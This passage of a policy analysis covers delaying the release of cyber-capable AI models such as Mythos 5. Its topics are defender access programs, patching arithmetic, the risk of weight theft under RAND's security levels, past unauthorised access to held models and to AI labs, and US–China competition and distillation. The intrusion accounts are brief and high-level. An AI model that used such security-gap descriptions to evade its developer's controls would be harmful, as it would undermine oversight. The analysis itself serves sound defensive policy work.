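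Developers can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because customers can't tell the model to write an exploit. It is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. In September, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services based on its Daybreak models. Such services answer much of the objection, because thousands of organizations can benefit from a model while its developer keeps it on hold. They would have answered more of it if they had been available when Anthropic's hold began in April.

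### Proposals for earlier access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed something like Glasswing a year before it existed. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025, proposes "differential access", which means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote the least dangerous tools widely, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. They would give selected defenders first access to even the most dangerous tools, so that those defenders could prepare for attackers with similar ones.

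The 2025 report suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Glasswing. But *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defenses at the organizations that needed it most. It points out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often have old systems and too few security staff. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market.

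Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to help in three stages. It would first choose whom to help, either companies with many customers, such as cloud providers, or services whose failure would do the most harm. Developers and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools for particular workplaces and test those tools on digital copies of a plant's control systems, so that a mistake couldn't stop the real plant. Finally, engineers would work alongside the staff who use the tools. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals, with digital copies of hospital systems for testing.

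Other proposals also give the government a larger role. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programs important but limited and want a federal effort to expand them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. In August, more than 150 organizations joined OpenAI in asking governments to speed up trusted access. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends using cheaper models for most of the searching and saving the most advanced models for the hardest problems. That would let many defenders start before they get access to a held model.

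The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, doubts that tiered access is the best approach. It argues that defenders have always had to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and that AI hasn't changed this. That is true, but the order in which people get a new model affects who finds the flaws first. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted access also delays useful products, divides organizations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its own model.

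### When does a hold favor defenders?

A simple calculation shows how the result depends on the share of systems that vetted defenders can repair and on when attackers get a substitute model. Suppose a developer holds a model for six weeks. Vetted software makers cover a share *c* of the vulnerable systems and start repairs on the first day, while everyone else starts when the hold ends on day 42. Once repairs start, owners patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days, as in the earlier example. Attackers get an equivalent model on day *s*, no later than day 42.

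Attackers' opportunity is the number of vulnerable systems multiplied by the number of days attackers can use such a model against them. If the developer released the model to everyone on the first day, this would average 60/ln 2, or about 87 days per system. A hold multiplies the figure by *c* × 2^(−*s*/60) + (1 − *c*) × (1 + (42 − *s*)/87). The first term covers systems that owners have been patching since the first day, and the second covers systems that stay unpatched until the hold ends. The table shows how much the hold changes attackers' opportunity compared with immediate release.

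| Share of vulnerable systems covered | Attackers have a substitute from day 0 | From day 21 | Not before day 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +34% | +11% | −12% |
| 70% | +15% | −8% | −27% |
| 90% | +5% | −17% | −35% |

If attackers have no substitute for the model, excluded defenders lose nothing by waiting, because they start repairs on the same day that attackers get it. They are worse off if attackers get a substitute before the release. If vetted makers cover 70% of systems, the hold helps overall only if it keeps attackers without a substitute for at least about 13 days.

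The first two columns are probably too pessimistic if the substitute is a rival's public release, since excluded defenders could use that model too. They are more accurate when attackers have a stolen copy, or when a public model's safeguards stop honest users but not determined criminals. The last column is too optimistic if the vetted makers can't fix what they find. If they repair nothing during the six weeks, the benefit is zero however many systems they cover.

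The April hold probably favored defenders of phones and browsers. Apple and Google had Mythos Preview from the start and could fix their own code and send patches directly to users. There is also little sign that criminals had an equally capable model in the first weeks. Water utilities were in a much weaker position. Few organizations in their industry had access before June, and many of the known flaws in their equipment had no fix.

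## Could a model be stolen while it is held back?

While a developer holds back a finished model, the model weights are still stored on its computers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. After such a theft, the thief could use the model while the hold would still keep it from hospitals and software makers.

### What a thief gains

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, gives estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. The computing power to run a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The architecture is harder to keep secret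 than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

A stolen copy also lacks most of the safeguards, because they run on the developer's servers. There, classifiers check requests, and the company looks for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. The model is also trained to refuse some requests, and that training is part of the weights, but whoever has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

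Anthropic's publicly sold Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but more classifiers around it, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So a thief who copied Fable 5's weights from those servers would have Mythos 5.

### Before training, during a hold and after release

| Stage | What a thief could take | What the thief would gain |
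| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Older models and research know-how | Nothing from the new model |
| During a hold | The new weights | A capability that nobody else outside the vetted group has |
| After general release | The same weights, probably from more machines | Freedom from the safeguards on a model that others can also use |

A model's weights can be stolen from the day training ends, so a developer has to guard them whether or not it delays release. A delay makes a stolen copy more useful to the thief, who can attack systems whose owners have no access to the same model. After release, a stolen copy is mainly useful for requests that the safeguards would block, so more effective safeguards leave more reason to steal the weights.

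Anthropic's August report, as the blogger summarizes it, also says that stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it harder to get the model's abilities without safeguards in other ways. Holding the model back also removes the option of buying access.

Developers also keep using a model internally while they hold it back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, generating data and work by AI agents. The weights therefore have to be on working machines that many employees and programs can access, even if customers can't.

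A training delay leaves no new weights to steal, though a thief could still take the methods for producing them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A thief would need a great deal of computing power to train a model with it. But research continues during the delay, so the developer keeps adding to the know-how it has to protect.

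### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments. It listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five grades of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed against attackers of the same grade.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
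| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, so the judgments behind the top two levels are less certain. RAND also warned that it might be underestimating the threat, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

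The study also predates AI models that can find zero-days cheaply. A criminal group with a Mythos-class model might now carry out some attacks that RAND thought only a state could. If so, a company that met level 3 in 2024 would need better protection to stop the same group today.

### Where the developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were not fully at level 3, and that level 3 is well below what they would need against China.

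Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said RAND conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. The exact ratings are therefore uncertain, but Anthropic's own August report supports the main conclusion. In it, Anthropic says its protections are designed to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using unknown flaws. It says no frontier developer meets that higher standard. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so a rating slightly below it would be consistent with Anthropic's description.

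Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April because Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

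That was a large effort for a company in a close race, but its protections still didn't cover state attackers. So during the April hold, Anthropic expected well-resourced attackers to want the model and did not expect its security to stop the most capable of them.

Both companies later took further steps to protect weights. OpenAI placed limits on Astra in August, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next frontier Claude model, a delay Rojas covered in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

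### What intruders have reached so far

Outsiders used Mythos Preview while it was being held back. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a small group had been using the model continuously since its release, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's August report describes what is probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed the weights.

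This was misuse of an account, so Anthropic could end it by canceling the key, which would not have stopped anyone from running a stolen copy of the weights. But the contractors had access for two weeks before Anthropic noticed, which is a third of a six-week hold. Anthropic now requires organizations in its verification program to change their keys weekly. The same rule for its contractors could have cut their access to a week at most.

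Friendly hackers have got further into the companies themselves. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, Rao notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and took over two employee accounts. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (2026) that security testers had used flaws in other companies' products to get into Anthropic's Slack, where its staff exchange messages. Neither group is known to have reached any model weights, but RAND expects a company's internal messages to contain some of its research know-how.

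Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a held-back frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a state that succeeded would want to keep it secret and, according to RAND, most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Leading models have leaked before, however. RAND counts one certain case and arguably a second, involving models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies of the weights to selected early users, and one of those users passed the model on. Today's trusted access programs avoid this danger by letting members use the model through a server without receiving the weights.

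### How likely is a theft during a hold?

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals a model's weights, spread evenly over the year. The chance that the weights stay safe for a year is 0.9, so the chance of a theft within *t* years is 1 − 0.9^*t*. That chance is 1.2% over six weeks and 7.6% over nine months.

The 10% is only an example, and the risk probably doesn't stay constant once the developer has announced the model. Every intelligence agency then knows that there is something new to steal and that nobody can buy it. RAND also points out that several attackers together are more likely to succeed than any one of them. But a major operation takes time to prepare, so a short hold might end before an attacker who started on the day of the announcement could get in.

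| Assumption | Chance of theft in six weeks | Chance of theft in nine months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant risk of 10% a year | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Announcement triples the rate | 3.6% | 21% |
| Announcement triples the rate, but attackers first need three months to prepare | 0% | 15% |
| Five independent attackers, each with a 10% chance a year | 5.9% | 33% |

The zero in the third row is too optimistic if an attacker is already inside the company's network when the model is finished. The developer can reduce the risk by improving its security during the hold.

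For a six-week hold, even the higher estimates of theft risk only slightly weaken the case for waiting. In the previous section's example, where vetted software makers cover 70% of vulnerable systems and attackers have no substitute, the hold reduces attackers' opportunity by 27%. If the model is stolen partway through, the average reduction is about 7%. A 1.2% chance of theft therefore lowers the expected reduction by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a 5.9% chance lowers it by a little over one point. Theft is a much more serious objection to a nine-month hold.

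That example assumes that a theft gives the model to attackers in general. If current security stops most criminals, the most likely thief is a state, which would probably keep the weights to itself and use them against selected targets. Most water utilities and small companies would then be no worse off, but a defense ministry or a telephone company might be in much more danger. A thief who published the weights would do the most widespread harm, because any criminal could then run the model without safeguards and nobody could recall it.

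### What better protection would cost

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest protection. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, noted that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops and other hardware outside their data centers, but predicted that this would become less common. Removing those copies would inconvenience some researchers but wouldn't affect vetted defenders. Using fewer data centers is harder because each one serves customers, but a held model has few customers.

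RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, which developers can address by limiting staff access. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights. RAND argues that most work with a model doesn't require reading the full weights, so employees can use it through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. These controls slow research more than they slow outside defenders.

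Weights are also very large files, so limiting outgoing data can slow a theft. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the developer limits the data leaving the machines that hold it to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the model over the network, and would have about a fifth of it after six weeks. The same allowance could carry roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text a day, or 12.5 million for each of 200 organizations. The developer could therefore keep a strict limit while giving trusted organizations access, but this would be much harder after general release, when there is far more legitimate traffic. The limit also wouldn't stop someone who can change it or carry away a disk.

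Isolating the hardware completely would make theft much harder still, but it would end remote access for everyone, including the defenders whose repairs are the reason for holding the model back. A scanning service such as Claude Security could run over a much narrower connection than one that lets customers direct the model themselves. Such a service would suit software makers better than a hospital that needs help during an attack. Isolation would also hamper the developer, whose own staff use held models heavily.

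Companies probably can't reach level 5 without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to get there. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a technical standard for data centers, appeared in 2026. A government could warn companies about particular attackers and help screen their staff. But a government that treated a model like a military secret would probably restrict who could use it, which could shut out Project Glasswing's foreign members.

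Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American companies should not push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers, because a theft would erase the lead they are racing to build. That could mean a very long wait, since Anthropic says nobody meets that standard yet. A more modest approach is for developers to finish as much of the security work as possible before training ends. The weights would then have that protection from the first day, and developers wouldn't have to keep other defenders waiting longer for the model while they secured their own computers.

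## Does Chinese competition rule out American delays?

A common argument against American delays is that China would use the time to catch up. It runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. An American delay would shrink the lead.
3. A smaller lead would be dangerous.
4. China would not wait as well.

Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of this argument. In the essay that announced the company's training delay, Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China. But he evidently doesn't think Chinese competition rules out every delay, since he had just announced one. The argument applies best to a long halt in training. Holding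 back a finished model reduces the American lead much less, and might even increase it.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. In April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on a range of general tasks and put it about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report.

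China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) noted that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. If the best score rises by 4% a year, a model 2.7% behind is about eight months behind.

Cyber ability needs separate tests. In June, security researchers said that GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu, equaled Mythos at finding bugs in some situations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But it was much weaker at carrying out a whole attack. In July, British and American government testers tried Chinese models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3, a newer model from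 Beijing's Moonshot AI, reached step 17. The best American models reached step 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* was more favorable, finding Kimi K3 particularly good at adapting published exploits and turning partial access into a complete attack. Those skills are useful against machines whose owners haven't installed available patches.

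Moonshot announced an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new ranges with stronger defenses than the older ones. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from early June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November, so anyone can now download a Mythos-class model.

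In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the gap for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. CSIS summarizes other people's assessments of what China can do, and those assessments may also cover models that aren't on public sale.

| Source | What it assesses | Estimated Chinese lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Frontier models in general | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
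| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber ability of open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the models' dates |
| CSIS | China's cyber ability as a whole | Between none and slightly under a year |

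The tests in the table cover published models, and Chinese developers may have better unpublished ones. Moonshot had one that was better at hacking. The company removed hacking-related material from the training of the version it published, and that version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. American companies have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell how the best models on each side compare.

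### What a delay takes from the lead

During a deployment hold, the developer can keep using the model internally and can give the government access. In June, while ordinary customers still had no access to Mythos, the press reported that Anthropic had about half a dozen engineers working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, presumes that the targets were China and Iran. A hold also keeps the model from Chinese companies and spies, unless they steal it. In purely military terms, a hold can therefore increase the American advantage.

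A developer can also keep improving a model while delaying its release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so Moonshot did not repeat pretraining. About three months of this work took Kimi from far behind the best American models to the level they had reached in June. An American company could do similar work on a model it was holding back, and after six weeks might release a better model than the one it started with.

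A training delay does postpone the next model. A six-week delay would shorten the American lead by six weeks at most, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days suggests a much smaller loss. The national lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google continue, Anthropic may fall behind them without the United States losing much ground to China. The United States would lose more ground if every American company had to delay training.

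A hold does shorten the time in which an American company can sell a model that no Chinese company can match. The table shows how much of that time a hold would use up if Chinese developers kept to their schedule. The 37-week hold comes from the earlier patching example.

| American lead | Used up by a 6-week hold | Used up by a 37-week hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 28% | All of it, and 3.5 months more |
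| 8 months | 17% | All of it, and about two weeks more |
| 12 months | 12% | 71% |

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026), an assessment by the political risk firm Stratfor, warned that American limits on releases could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Those rivals were already doing well. Huxiu reported that CNAS had found Chinese models to be up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones, and ChinaTechNews reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used of the more than 400 models on OpenRouter.

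Customers who choose models on price probably aren't waiting for Anthropic's most expensive one, so a short delay would lose few of them. A foreign bank that wants the most capable model is more likely to sign with a competitor during the wait. The developer also learns less about a model while delaying its release, because fewer customers report mistakes or try it on unfamiliar work. Staff and vetted users can replace some of that feedback, but they won't use the model in as many ways.

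### How dangerous is a smaller lead?

A lead over China in cyber ability protects the United States mainly by giving it time to repair vulnerable systems. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If Chinese spies got an equal model before the government had repaired those systems, they could do enormous damage. An American company that releases its model immediately to stay ahead of China in sales may leave the country less time for repairs.

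Claims about the wider importance of a lead are harder to support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also affect who would win a conflict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says the case for giving up regulation centers on an assumption that a country becomes safer by racing ahead without safety measures. The Trump administration believes that America must maintain or increase its pace to outcompete China, which CSIS likewise considers unsubstantiated.

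A small lead can also be dangerous because of how it affects governments' decisions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that their model combines features of nuclear arms races and races to patent an invention. States must choose between gaining power and avoiding a catastrophe, as they do in a nuclear arms race. They are also uncertain who will finish first, and whoever does gains an advantage, as in a patent race.

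A simpler example with the same ingredients shows why a close rival encourages risk. Suppose a state is *L* months ahead in a race to an important technology and considers a safety delay of *d* months. Let the chance that its rival finishes first be 1/(1 + e^((*L* − *d*)/2)), where the 2 stands for a moderate amount of uncertainty about the real lead. The state considers a disaster twice as bad as losing the race, so it accepts the delay only if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by at least half as much as it raises the chance of losing. For a delay of six weeks, or 1.4 months, the results are:

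| Lead | Chance of losing without the delay | Chance of losing with it | Fall in disaster risk needed to justify the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 27% | 43% | 7.8 percentage points |
| 5 months | 8% | 14% | 3.3 points |
| 8 months | 2% | 4% | 0.9 points |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.1 points |

If the delay would lower the chance of disaster by two percentage points, a state with an eight-month lead would accept it and a state with a five-month lead would refuse. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect to a shorter lead. If the 2 in the formula becomes 4, the state with the eight-month lead needs a reduction of 2.1 points, so it would refuse too. A government that suspects China of having secret models may therefore act as if its lead were smaller than public tests suggest. A state will also take more risk the more it fears its rival compared with a disaster.

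The example fits a training delay, which postpones the finish. Holding back a finished model leaves *d* close to zero, because the government and the developer can already use the technology. The example also assumes that the race has a finish and that losing it does lasting harm, which Bauschard doubts.

A large lead may push the other side into taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and could help them catch up. The volunteers also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, so caution on one side might encourage caution on the other. Governments may not behave as the volunteers did, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would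 make Chinese developers more careful.

### Does a hold keep training material from China?

Chinese developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. Without access to the stronger model's weights, a developer can send it many questions, record the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones.

On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to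 train home-grown rivals* (2026).

Sources in the same Reuters report disagree about how important distillation is. An unnamed American official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's view is close to the official's. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company said Chinese rivals were rapidly catching up through unauthorized distillation and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with these rivals, so it would profit from tighter controls.

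Computing power may matter more than distillation in the long run, and a deployment hold doesn't give China more chips. Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to computing power, and Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China still has to catch up in high-end chips.

A delay keeps the new model's answers from Chinese developers. If matching an American model depended entirely on those answers, a six-week hold would delay the Chinese version by six weeks too, and the American company would lose none of its lead in sales. If only half of the work depended on them, the Chinese version would be about three weeks late. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because Chinese companies can distill other American models while they wait.

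Distillation may also be a poor way to learn hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. Publicly sold American models refuse many requests for exploits, so a company that copies their answers gets few examples to learn from. But those answers still contain plenty of ordinary code, which can improve hacking indirectly. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found its model's hacking ability rose with more general training, without anyone setting out to teach it. A hold may therefore slow Chinese cyber progress more by withholding a model's ordinary code than by withholding its exploits.

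### Would China wait?

The Chinese government already checks AI services before they reach the public. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. These rules mainly concern the content that models produce for Chinese users, and they exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China. However, officials could add cyber tests to the existing checks.

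The government has reasons to want quick publication, though. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and the Beijing Municipal Government's website promoted Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The Chinese introduction to the CNAS report (republished by Huxiu from the magazine 文化纵横) adds a strategic motive. It argues that the United States can use the world's dependence on American software as a weapon, as it did against Russia, and that the spread of Chinese AI is starting to break that dependence. Someone who sees open-weight models this way will be suspicious of an American request to delay them.

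China is exposed to the same attacks as everyone else. A criminal could use Kimi K3.1 Pro against a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. In a 2024 framework, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities and makes attacks easier to carry out. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's official time.

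At least one Chinese company has shown some restraint. Moonshot told China Daily that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed security-related material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could use recently published flaws to take control of programs such as the Linux kernel, giving it source code, a short hint and up to three attempts. Maier notes that the cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points but left it at 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. AISI later confirmed through its own tests that the model remained very capable.

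Moonshot faces the same competitive problem as American developers. By its own figures, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the test, so attackers who wanted a free model for this kind of work had a better one anyway. Moonshot also has another reason to keep releasing strong models, because it hopes to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. It removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill but did not delay the release for software repairs. Customers could use the model on the day it was announced, and Moonshot promised the weights within two weeks.

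According to Maier, one reason Moonshot gave for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro was that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot made that a rule for future releases, an American hold would delay Moonshot's open-weight models too, because the closed models would become public later. But so far this reasoning applies to a single release, and DeepSeek would not have to follow it.

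Goldstein doubts that China would join a pause in development, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to weaken the American advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for every state that mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable, if each can trust the others to hold back. This is the assurance game described earlier, with countries instead of companies. Moonshot's conduct supports neither view strongly, because a private company's partial restraint is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

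### How long could an American hold last?

Even if every American company waited, Chinese open-weight releases would limit how long the wait would be useful. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by July 27, was the strongest open-weight model the government testers had tried, but it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised by November 4, then matched the newer Mythos 5. Open-weight models therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview between 16 and 30 weeks after its announcement.

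A six-week hold fits well within that time. In the earlier example, where owners patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days, they would patch about 73% in 16 weeks and 91% in 30 weeks. Reaching 95% would take 37 weeks, which would be too long unless Chinese developers also waited. These figures apply to criminals who depend on free models. A Chinese intelligence agency with an unpublished model could attack sooner, and a hold gives much less assurance against it.

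An American developer could allow for this by testing each new Chinese model and releasing its own withheld model once a Chinese one matched it. It would rarely have needed to do this in 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, long before any open-weight Chinese model did.

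## How has the US government treated release delays since 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he gave up much of the government's small influence over frontier models. In June 2026, without any new law from Congress, his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a launch.

### What changed in 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump repealed President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers to give the government their safety test results, which the new administration called overly burdensome, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. It had also required cloud companies to keep records on foreign customers, including those training large models that could help with cyberattacks, as Biden told Congress in the U.S. House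 of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

Neither rule let an official postpone a release, so a developer could report alarming test results and sell the model the same day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes both rules as small compared with what Trump's administration built in 2026.

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called on the United States to "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors" and to remove regulatory barriers (The Washington Times, 2025). The administration also renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). The institute had never been able to make a developer delay a release,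 because it tested models only with the developer's agreement, and that testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with CAISI, which *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

| Power | Under Biden | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
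| Demand the results of developers' safety tests | Yes | Repealed |
| Make cloud companies keep records on foreigners who train large models | Ordered in 2023 | Repealed |
| Test a model before release if the developer agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Require a license before foreigners receive a sensitive technology | Yes | Yes |
| Delay a release to the American public | No | No |

Trump's repeal therefore deprived the government of information about new models but did not reduce its power over when companies released them. Trump had left the power to license exports in place, and that power mattered most in 2026.

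### The order Trump refused to sign

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 divided the administration. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes three camps, based on Politico's reporting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries could turn such models into weapons. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as Trump's chief AI adviser, put innovation first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to volunteer an early look at new models.

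The order ready for signing in May took Bessent and Wiles's approach. Developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

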